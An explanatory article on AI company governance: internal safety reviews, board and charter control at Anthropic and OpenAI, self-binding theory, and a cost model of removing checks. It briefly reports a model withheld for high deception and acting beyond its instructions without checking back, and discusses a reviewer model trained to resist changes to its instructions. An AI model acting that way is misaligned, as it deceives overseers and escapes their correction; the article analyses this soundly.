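# How AI developers try to make their own safety checks hard to remove

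## Who can overrule a safety review inside an AI company

Companies that develop advanced AI test each new model before they release it, and their own managers decide what to do about the results. Some have also set up a check on themselves, a body or rule that can stop or delay their leaders' plans. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that chooses most of its directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit above the business, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. Both companies also publish a scaling policy, a set of rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous ability. The people who create such checks usually keep some power to change them.

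### From the test result to the charter

A company's internal safety review consists of the people, committees and procedures that judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use or release. That judgement starts with the staff who test the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how they contain a model in sealed-off computing environments during research, test and monitor its behaviour when employees begin to use it, and guard against misuse once the public has access. Because managers hire the reviewers and arrange their work, they can weaken the review without overruling it. Whether something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026 is disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI denied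 this and said the team remained.

The test results then go to a group that makes a recommendation. OpenAI describes this step in unusual detail in an appendix to its scaling policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve for one year. The chief executive can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to “filibuster”. Changes to the policy follow the same route, so the chief executive has the last word among managers on both the policy and decisions about individual models.

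The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), which compares developers' safety practices, recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the advisory group. It is harder to establish who can overrule whom at other companies. The same index urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that Anthropic's prospectus for investors does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

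An internal safety review can matter a good deal even though managers may overrule it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a commercially valuable product, but weak evidence about who would win a disagreement, since nothing in OpenAI's public account suggests that the chief executive wanted to release the model and could not.

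The chief executive answers to the board of directors, a small group of people legally responsible for the company. Most large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under that state's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the company's founding document provides otherwise. The board picks the chief executive and can dismiss them. OpenAI's board can also reverse a release decision or order a different course. But directors learn most of what they know about a model from the managers they oversee, and they can reverse only decisions they hear about. A dismissal can also be undone, as when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned four days later.

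In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can usually remove them. In Delaware, directors cannot remove one another, a rule that Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* traces through a 2010 court decision. If a board blocks a release that the stockholders want, they might therefore replace it with directors who could approve the release.

The last step is the charter, or certificate of incorporation, which is a US corporation's founding legal document. It sets out what kinds of shares exist and which carry votes, so it determines who elects the directors. In Delaware, the board normally proposes a change to the charter and the holders of a majority of the votes approve it, although a charter can require more than that. Such a change can shift power without anyone dismissing a director. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous blog post *Anthropic's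 corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the trust chose four of Anthropic's seven directors, holders of common stock chose two, and outside investors with a separate class of stock chose one. Anthropic then rewrote its share structure to sell stock to the public, and its founders now control the vote on the three seats that the trust does not fill.

### Owners, controllers and managers

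In a large technology company, different people often own the business, choose its directors and run it, whereas one person may do all three in a small family firm. These roles can be separated because a company can issue classes of shares with different rights. One class may carry one vote per share and another none, while both receive the same profit per share. A class can also carry votes but no claim on profits.

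Companies commonly have more than one class of stock, usually so that founders can raise money from the public and keep most of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that first sold shares to the US public in 2025 had more than one class. Among companies of all kinds, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

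Tern Labs, an invented company, has 1,000 shares. An investment fund holds 800 non-voting shares, the retired founder holds 150 voting shares, and the employees hold the other 50 voting shares. A hired chief executive, who has no shares, runs the company. The fund is the main owner, with 80% of the economic stake, but it can do little about a decision it dislikes except complain or sell. The founder has only 15% of the economic stake but has 150 of the 200 votes, which is enough to elect every director. The chief executive decides what Tern Labs releases and keeps that power as long as the founder's directors are content.

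A company's controllers are those who can choose its directors or change its charter, whether or not they own most of the shares. At Tern Labs, the founder is the controller. If the chief executive releases a new model over the safety staff's objections, the fund with the most money at stake cannot stop the release. The founder can stop it through the board, but only if the founder hears about the dispute in time and cares about it.

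### How Anthropic and OpenAI arrange control

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. However, as Anthropic explained when it announced its trust, the form gives directors legal latitude to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Courts have also had few chances to say how directors must balance these interests. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that Delaware's business court first ruled on the duties of a PBC's directors on July 29, 2026.

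The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to restrain Anthropic, whose shares began trading publicly in November 2026. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that it is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a stated aim rather than to look after property for someone else's benefit. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect a majority of its directors through a special share.

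The founders prevail on most other questions put to a stockholder vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, provides for a single share with 50.1% of the votes and no economic rights. A company owned by the seven founders holds that share. By Lichtenberg's numbers, the founders' ordinary shares amount to roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Amazon and Google hold stock that carries votes only where the law requires them. Public shareholders get votes, but the company warns that they “generally will not be able to affect the outcome” of anything put to stockholders. Two of the founders who control the 50.1% share, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, also manage the company and sit on its board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes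 from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is meant to hold the business to its mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the business when the restructuring closed, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. However, according to the *November update* from the advocacy group Not For Private Gain, others can also remove those directors, though only the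 Foundation can appoint them. Altman, the chief executive, sits on the Foundation's board, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business.

### Why a company would want a check on itself

Anthropic said it created the Trust because of the possibility of extreme events. Some harms from AI would fall on people who have no contract with the company and cannot bargain with it over price or terms. Meanwhile, elections, lawsuits and pay in stock push a corporation's directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic wanted someone who could make sure its leaders would examine a model for catastrophic risks even when they could profit from being first to market. The underlying worry is that founders who are cautious while their company is small may judge differently when a rival is ahead and their investors are waiting for a return.

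The same pressure can affect the people who supervise. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, “it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits.”

Companies also want others to trust them. OpenAI says the accountability measures in its scaling policy are partly meant to earn the trust of the public, governments and other developers. Researchers who worry about the technology may also be more willing to join a company that has limited its own freedom to override safety decisions. But wanting to be trusted gives a company less reason to build a strong check than distrust of its own future judgement does. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a check would hold until a serious conflict tests it, so a company that cared only about its reputation could manage with a weak one.

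Suppose the founder of Tern Labs fears a future race with competitors, and so sets up a committee of outside scientists and has the charter changed so that no model can be released without their consent. Two years later, a competitor launches a stronger product, and the committee refuses to let Tern release its model. The founder still has three quarters of the votes, and so can choose a board that will help change the charter back and release the model.

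If those at the top of the chain can redesign every step below them, arguably no step restrains them. The committee at Tern Labs lasted exactly as long as the founder wanted it to. But abolishing it took a board meeting and a vote, and might have lost the company some of its scientists and a good deal of public trust. The founder could also have made abolition harder at the start, for instance by giving the committee a veto over any change to its own powers, but a badly designed committee would then be just as hard to remove. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty when it announced the Trust. It wanted an arrangement that nobody could easily undo, but thought it rare to get such a thing right on the first try, so it allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

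## Can an owner bind itself?

When the founder of Tern Labs abolished the committee of outside scientists, a sceptic could say that the committee had never restrained the founder at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rule that someone can cancel at will does not bind that person.
2. A company's controllers can cancel any of its internal checks at will.
3. So no internal check binds the controllers.

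The conclusion applies only to the controllers. The committee did restrain Tern's chief executive, who could not have abolished it. But founders who distrust their own future judgement want a check that restrains them too.

### Hobbes and the parliament that cannot bind its successors

The argument goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Of Civill Lawes*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that a sovereign, whether a king or an assembly, is not subject to its own laws. He reasoned that “he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound,” because a sovereign can repeal any law it dislikes, and anyone who can be free whenever they like is already free.

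An owner can also escape its own rules less openly than by repealing them. Hobbes also held that whoever has the right to dissolve an assembly has the right to control it, and that the sovereign must appoint the law's interpreters, because otherwise an interpreter with a clever reading could become the lawmaker. A founder who would be embarrassed to abolish a safety committee might instead control it by threatening to dissolve it, or pick a lawyer who finds that its rules do not cover the model in question.

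The British constitution raises the same question. On the traditional view, Parliament can make or repeal any law, so no Parliament can stop a later one from repealing its laws. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. If Parliament's power is "continuing", every Parliament has all of it, and none can reduce its successors' power. If it is "self-embracing", a Parliament can use it to limit Parliament permanently. Hart compared this with the question of whether an all-powerful god could give up some of its power. Both kinds are coherent, but an institution cannot have both at once. Which kind it has depends on the rule that its courts and officials accept, not on logic, and Hart thought that British courts accepted the continuing kind.

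Hobbes assumed that a sovereign can always undo the limits it sets on itself. A company's controllers, however, get their power from state law and a charter, and the law lets them give some of it away. In Delaware, if a charter requires a larger vote than usual for a particular decision, only the same larger vote can remove that requirement. If stockholders with 60% of the votes add a charter rule that abolishing a safety committee takes two thirds, they can then no longer abolish it on their own. At Tern Labs, the founder has 75% of the votes and could still abolish the committee alone under the same rule.

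### Tying oneself to the mast

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on the idea that people can gain by limiting their own choices. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled being struck in graduate school by the thought that weakness is often an advantage in a negotiation, and that burning one's own bridges may be enough to defeat an opponent. Threats can't make an army retreat if it has destroyed its only way back.

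People can also restrain themselves with a rule they remain free to break, if breaking it carries a penalty. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) gives the example of a dieter who authorises an employer to cut the dieter's wages by 5% for every extra kilo gained in a month. The dieter can still overeat, but will probably eat less because the employer gains from enforcing the cut.

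In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax. The political theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of self-binding in work on rational choice. *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), explains that people may bind themselves because they fear a passing passion or a lasting change in what they want, or because they expect a plan that looks best today to look worse when they have to carry it out. They remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or avoid finding out that it exists. A founder who expects to become less cautious once a rival is ahead has much the same reasons to do this as Ulysses had.

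Elster once treated constitutions as a case of a society binding itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, but he later changed his mind. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, calls this "too stark" but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and notes that Ulysses, besides having himself tied up, put wax in the rowers' ears. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes makes a related criticism in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, that Ulysses was a single commander whose crew already obeyed him, whereas a people writing its first constitution has no such commander.

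Seip's remark fits many companies. A founder who plans to sell shares can write a safety rule they already agree with into the charter, so that it restricts only the people who buy in later. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes binding others from binding oneself using two imaginary governments. One puts a ban on Sunday trading into the constitution, which restricts shopkeepers and later governments but doesn't stop the present government from doing anything it wanted to do. The other puts in a ban on subsidies to state-owned firms because nobody believes its threats to stop paying them, and so gives up a choice of its own. Both bans are equally hard to repeal, so an investor or employee who wants to know whether a founder is bound needs to ask which of the founder's own choices the rule takes away.

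The story also shows how much self-binding depends on other people refusing to undo it on request. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who observed that the crew carried out Ulysses's command by refusing to untie him, despite his later orders and threats.

The claim that a rule does not bind someone who can cancel it at will is therefore true only if “at will” means alone, immediately and without losing anything. The dieter is bound by a rule even though there is some way to cancel it. So the sceptic has to show that a company's controllers can remove a check without waiting, losing anything or asking anyone.

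### Several controllers with different interests

In most companies, no one person can remove a safety check alone. Control is often shared among several people, and each may need the others' votes. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, may disagree about a particular release, leave the company or fall out. A change to the charter also normally needs approval from both directors and stockholders, some of whom may have legal duties or financial interests that the others do not.

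Controllers can also give power away, for instance by giving a special share to a trust or signing an agreement with a regulator. Anyone whose consent is needed to change the charter becomes one of the controllers, and all the controllers together can still cancel any rule they like. But a rule that the whole group can cancel may still bind each member, just as a contract binds each party even though both can agree to end it.

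The legal scholar Daryl Levinson raises a harder objection in *Parchment and Politics* (2011). He argues that the common explanations for why governments keep their promises, such as courts, separated powers and constitutions, are incomplete because they leave open why those institutions should be any more stable than the promises they protect. The same objection applies to an AI developer whose charter protects its safety committee, since something also has to stop the owner from removing that clause.

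A state may be unable to bind itself completely, since a rule that forbids a change may itself be changeable. Article 79 of Germany's constitution forbids amending certain basic articles, but Sánchez-Cuenca argues that Article 79 can itself be amended, and that the whole constitution would become void if enough people decided so. A company is better placed because it operates under laws and courts it does not control. Its founders cannot repeal Delaware's corporation statute, for example. Individuals get much less help from the law. A 1984 review in Partisan Review reports Schelling's observation that the law generally refuses to enforce people's attempts to restrain themselves, so they cannot have themselves held at a weight-loss farm after they change their minds. Even for a company, a court helps only if someone has the right to bring a case and wants to do so.

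### England after 1688

England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which William and Mary replaced James II, is the standard historical example of a government that became more credible by sharing power. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) asked why lenders trusted the English state so much more in the following years. They argued that identically worded rules work quite differently depending on whether the ruler can readily revise them.

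Earlier Stuart kings had borrowed on promises that nobody could make them keep. In 1617, James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year ended, he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 for repayment. The courts offered little protection, since the Stuarts dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

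After the Revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges as it pleased. North and Weingast argue that wealthy people, including the state's lenders, could now block a default through their representatives. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade. William could afford a major war against France, although he had less freedom than James.

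This is a weak example of self-binding, however. North and Weingast themselves write that the Crown's opponents forced the changes on it, "often violently". Parliament had deposed two kings within living memory and could threaten to depose a third. In return for the settlement, it also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which William badly wanted. Seip would have recognised this as one group binding another and paying it to accept.

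Later scholars have questioned how much the new institutions achieved. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that giving more people a veto is neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility, because it matters whose interests they represent. Most members of Parliament were landowners, who stood to pay lower taxes if the state defaulted. Stasavage argues that lenders were safe mainly when the Whig party, a coalition that included them, controlled Parliament and the ministries, and that interest rates were lower in those periods. In France, a 1715 proposal to limit the king's power was even meant to make a default easier.

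Other critics find no sharp break at 1688. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) summarises their evidence, including that English interest rates did not match the best rates on the continent until 1730. Cox still defends the Revolution's importance, but for different reasons. James II had received most of his revenue for life, whereas Parliament granted William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then a year, so he always faced a date when the money would stop. Cox estimates that Parliament could cut off about 7% of the Crown's annual revenue under James and about 69% under William and Mary. By 1700, tax receipts were three times their pre-Revolution average.

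A body with a veto is most useful when its members would lose by approving the wrong thing, and when the people it restrains have to keep coming back to it for something they need. Companies can take this lesson from Stasavage and Cox, who weaken the simpler claim that more vetoes make a promise safer.

### When removing a check pays

If a check can restrain people who are able to remove it, a simple model can describe how much. Let G be what the controllers gain by overriding the check, C what they lose by removing it, and D what they also lose because removal takes time. In this model, the check survives as long as C + D is greater than G.

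Suppose Tern's committee blocks a model for 20 weeks to run more tests. All the figures here are invented. Abolishing the committee would cost the founder $60 million: $10 million in legal fees and management time, $20 million to replace researchers who would resign, and $30 million in lost business from customers who would trust Tern less. In a quiet year, each week of earlier release is worth $2 million, so escaping the whole block would be worth $40 million. Abolishing the committee would take four of those weeks, which makes D $8 million. The total cost of $68 million exceeds the $40 million gain, so the founder leaves the committee alone.

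A year later, a rival launches a strong product, and each week of earlier release is worth $10 million. The committee hasn't changed, but G is now $200 million and C + D is only $100 million, so the founder abolishes the committee and gains a net $100 million.

| Situation | Value of one week | G | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival, removal takes 4 weeks | $2m | $40m | $60m | $8m | Committee survives |
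| Rival has launched, removal takes 4 weeks | $10m | $200m | $60m | $40m | Founder removes it |
| Rival has launched, removal takes 16 weeks | $10m | $200m | $60m | $160m | Committee survives |

If a week is worth g, the block lasts T weeks and removal takes d weeks, where d is less than T, then G is gT and D is gd. The owner keeps the check while C is greater than g(T − d). If removal takes four weeks, the owner keeps the committee as long as a week is worth less than $3.75 million.

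This calculation leaves out the model's danger, because the founder weighs only private gains and losses, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. A more capable model is likely to earn more per week and may also be more dangerous. If so, the committee will restrain the founder over minor products but fail to stop the dangerous ones it was set up to block.

Holding C fixed overstates how well the committee is protected. North and Weingast point out that a ruler whose survival is at stake cares much less about the future, so protecting a good reputation stops being worthwhile. If Tern's founder fears that the company may not last the year and counts the $30 million in future business at a third of its value, C falls to $40 million just as G rises. Reputation also matters less when a ruler can replace the people he offends. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's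 Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants operated on a large enough scale to supply him with money instead. An AI company likewise has less to fear from resignations if it can easily hire new researchers.

A check can also fail without anyone removing it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), by the economist Susanne Lohmann, models a government that appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is. Dismissing the banker would harm the government, so the banker holds firm in ordinary times and gives way when an extreme shock would make dismissal worthwhile. If Tern's scientists can estimate the point at which the founder would find it worthwhile to remove their committee, they may approve the release and keep the committee. Outsiders would see a properly signed approval from a committee with its powers intact. So if a company has never overruled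 its safety committee, that is poor evidence that the committee restrains it.

In Lohmann's model this escape route is useful because a strict rule on inflation does the most harm in an extreme shock. The argument applies less well to AI, because a very profitable opportunity to release a model is an extreme event for the company but gives no reason to think that the safety tests were wrong.

### Three ways to strengthen a check

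Judging by the model, a company can make a check harder to remove by increasing what it would lose if it removed the check, by making removal slower, or by giving someone else a veto.

A larger penalty helps only if it keeps pace with what the company could gain by breaking its commitment. A fixed penalty of $60 million may deter a small company but not a large one, so a penalty set as a share of the company's value would stay effective for longer. Someone also has to want to collect it, as the dieter's employer does. Resignations and public anger can also deter a company, but only if people find out what it has done. A company that promises to announce any change to its safety rules before the change takes effect therefore gives itself a little more reason not to weaken them, even if it keeps full power to do so.

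Unlike a fixed penalty, the loss from waiting grows with the value of each week. In the last row of the table, a 16-week wait protects the committee from removal where a four-week wait would not. If removal took 20 weeks or more, the founder would gain nothing from it however valuable each week became, since the committee would have finished its tests by then. Delay works only against a temporary block. If the scientists refused consent for two years, G would be $1.04 billion, and a founder who had to wait 16 weeks would still remove them. The wait also has to be written into the company's rules, because in Delaware holders of enough votes can usually act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The release must stay blocked during the wait, and any attempt to shorten the wait must take just as long.

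If someone else can veto the removal of a safety check, the founder can't remove it just because the gain from doing so has grown. The strength of the veto depends on whether the founder can persuade, pressure or replace the person who holds it. That person needs a secure position, independent information and interests that differ from the founder's. They also need other people to carry out their decisions. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave.

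Sánchez-Cuenca argues that delegation commits people only if the delegate has some real autonomy, and that a delegate with more autonomy can more easily use it against them. Tern's scientists might block a model out of professional rivalry or because they have come to dislike the founder, and anyone who gives away a working veto has to accept that risk.

All three methods are easier to adopt early. Sánchez-Cuenca observes that whatever makes a rule hard to repeal usually also makes it hard to pass. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law meant to balance the federal budget by 1991, but it could repeal the law as easily as it had passed it, and did so in 1990. Some rules, including many constitutions, are easy to adopt but hard to remove. A company has its best chance of adopting such a rule at the beginning, when a few founders can write what they like into the charter and no investor yet has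 a right to object.

### Binding oneself to a mistake

Early rules are also the ones their authors understand least. Holmes (1988) raises this worry about democracies in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asking why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today, and why a minority should be able to prevent its amendment. An AI company may face the same question after only ten years. A founder could require a test that later turns out to measure nothing useful, or give a veto to people who prove incompetent. If Tern's scientists must approve every release, they could even delay a corrected version of a model that is already causing harm.

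A company can also bind itself to the wrong thing on purpose. Sánchez-Cuenca reports an argument by the political scientist Adam Przeworski that governments, unlike Ulysses, usually commit themselves after the Sirens have started to sing. The pressure that would have led them to a bad decision leads them to a bad commitment instead. At Tern Labs, an investor might insist on a large penalty if the company misses a release date. The penalty would discourage the company from delaying a release out of caution, just as a good check discourages it from releasing recklessly.

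The usual answer is to make a rule slow to undo rather than permanent, and Anthropic likewise left a way to change its Trust. This lets a company correct a mistake, but it also lets the company drop a sound rule that has become inconvenient, and people inside the company can find it hard to tell which they are doing. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The later Ulysses may be bewitched, or he may have seen rocks that nobody knew about when he gave his first order.

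A well-designed procedure for dropping a safety rule can help distinguish a mistaken rule from one the company wants to drop because of competitive pressure. If the rule is mistaken, the reasons for dropping it will probably still hold in six months, and people with no money at stake should be able to see them. A fear of losing to a rival this spring may fade by then, and may not persuade anyone who would not share in the profits. A waiting period combined with the consent of someone disinterested is therefore better than making the rule very hard to drop, which deters good and bad changes alike. The exception is a rule that is doing serious harm, since people may suffer while the company waits. A narrow emergency power could deal with that, provided that the people who control the company do not decide what counts as an emergency.

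### An AI model as the safety reviewer

Suppose Tern replaces its scientists with an AI model. The model reads the test results for each new product and either approves or refuses its release, and Tern's rules forbid a release without the model's approval. It may be more thorough than the scientists were, and it has no shares or career to protect, so it might seem an ideal reviewer.

However, Tern writes the reviewer's instructions and holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. An engineer could change the instructions in a few minutes, retrain the model, leave out an awkward test result, or rerun the review until it produced an approval. There would be no committee members who could resign. In the model, C and D are both close to zero, so even a small gain would be enough reason to override the check. This is closer than any human committee to the case Hobbes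 described, because Tern would control both the rule and its interpreter.

Sánchez-Cuenca's account of delegation leads to the same conclusion. If people have complete control over a delegate, whatever tempts them to break their own rule will also tempt them to order the delegate to break it. This is true however good the reviewer's judgement is. A very good reviewer could still give valuable advice, and a written refusal might embarrass managers who went ahead anyway, but only if someone outside their control could read it.

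Tern could make the reviewer a real check by giving an outside organisation the only working copy and the right to choose the tests and publish the results. It could also require public notice and a three-month wait before any change to the instructions. The organisation and the waiting period would then restrain Tern, which could have had both with human reviewers. Alternatively, Tern could train the model to resist changes to its instructions. That would be a strange way to make AI safer, since nobody could easily correct the reviewer if its judgement were bad, and the founder could still switch it off and use another model.

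## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its power to choose directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the company's directors. The directors oversee the managers who decide what to release. Unlike Tern's outside scientists, the Trust cannot refuse a release itself.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, works in a similar way. The president nominates its governors, but once the Senate has confirmed them, they vote on interest rates as they see fit. A president who wants lower rates has to nominate people likely to favour lower rates and then wait. Anthropic's trustees have somewhat more control because they can also remove the directors they elect, while US law has traditionally let a president dismiss a governor only for cause.

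### What the trustees can do

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company's leaders and change who sits on the board. If they learned that managers planned to release a model with alarming test results, they could not order a delay. They could urge the directors to step in and, if that failed, replace the directors they had elected with people who took the risk more seriously. The new board would still have to vote to stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. It might also agree with the managers, because directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders and cannot simply take orders from whoever elected them.

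All this could take longer than the release itself. The power to appoint directors is better suited to a lasting disagreement about how to run the company, and its main effect may come before any disagreement starts. A chief executive who knows that most directors answer to people with no stake in the profits has a reason to drop plans those people would strongly oppose. In 2023, Anthropic described the Trust as, in effect, “a different kind of stockholder”. Like the Trust, ordinary stockholders rarely give managers orders, but managers still pay attention to them.

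The trustees can use this power well only if they know what the company is doing. According to an article by the lawyers who designed the Trust, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, trustees may request any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense.

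The Trust also gets advance notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company. According to loops, who read the charter in force in early October 2026, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they choose, but the trustees cannot veto the action. The examples loops gives do not include ordinary product releases, so the trustees may have to rely on managers or directors to tell them about a disputed release.

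### From one director to a majority

The Trust began as a “Long-Term Benefit Committee”, which Anthropic wrote into the documents for an early investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to improve the design and have outside lawyers look for weaknesses in it. In 2023, after a later investment round, the company changed its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. At the same time, it created a board seat for the investors in that round and later ones.

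Class T stock exists so that its holder can elect and remove directors. The Trust now holds a single share of it, which carries no economic rights and no vote on questions put to stockholders generally. Lichtenberg reports that the share has no expiry date.

The Trust's power grew in steps. The lawyers' article describes a five-member board on which the Trust would choose one director at first, then two and eventually three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money the company had raised, and Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic said it was going slowly because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting, and because a young company often works best when it has few people to satisfy.

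One of these steps came a set time after Anthropic's board determined that the company had raised a total of $6 billion. The blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes this part of an earlier charter and cites an estimate that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. Because the board made that determination, it had some influence over when the Trust would gain more power over it, but the four-year limit meant it could not delay this indefinitely.

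The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors on schedule. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates this right, which covers four of the seven seats, to February 2026.

### The directors it has chosen

By October 2026 the Trust appears to have appointed four directors, one of whom had already left.

| Director | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | May 2026 |
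| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a White House official in the first Trump administration | February 2026 | |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | |

Anthropic has publicly credited the Trust with appointing three directors. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee in January, the Trust's chair, Neil “Buddy” Shah, mentioned the Trust's work in appointing Kreps and Hastings. In April the company wrote on social media that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan. The Trust's role in choosing Liddell is less clear. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported the appointment on February 13. In the announcement, Anthropic quoted its president, Daniela Amodei, on why Liddell was the kind of person it wanted.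 loops points out that the company did not say the Trust had appointed Liddell, and infers the Trust's role because other people had filled every other seat.

The trustees have been slow to use their power. They could choose one director in 2023 but did not appoint Kreps until May 2024, at least five months later. They gained the right to choose four directors in February 2026 and had four in place by mid-April. Kreps resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on October 7. Between February and early October, all four seats were filled for at most seven weeks.

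The Trust may be slow to appoint directors because suitable candidates are scarce, not because the trustees are timid. A director must be willing to challenge a famous chief executive and have no serious conflicts of interest. loops presumes that such a conflict was why Kreps left. AI companies now sell to and compete with so many businesses that conflicts may rule out a large share of experienced executives. But the Trust's main power is to fill board seats, and it loses much of that power while it leaves them empty. The Trust is also not known to have removed a director.

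The Trust's choices affect which directors oversee safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Neither made a career in AI, although Narasimhan runs a company whose products regulators can reject after a bad trial. Hastings was the lead independent director.

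### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. Zinner reports that they do so by majority vote, and that trustees serve one-year terms that the other trustees can renew without limit.

Two of the first five trustees had worked closely on the risks of advanced technology. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a long history in national security. Of the other three, Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl ran the development charity Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson ran Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed projects in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most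 good.

Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. By late October 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment, the most recent, on October 21 in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

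The fifth place was vacant. Judging by the arrivals and departures that Anthropic and the press have reported, the Trust has had at least one vacancy since December 2023, and at times two.

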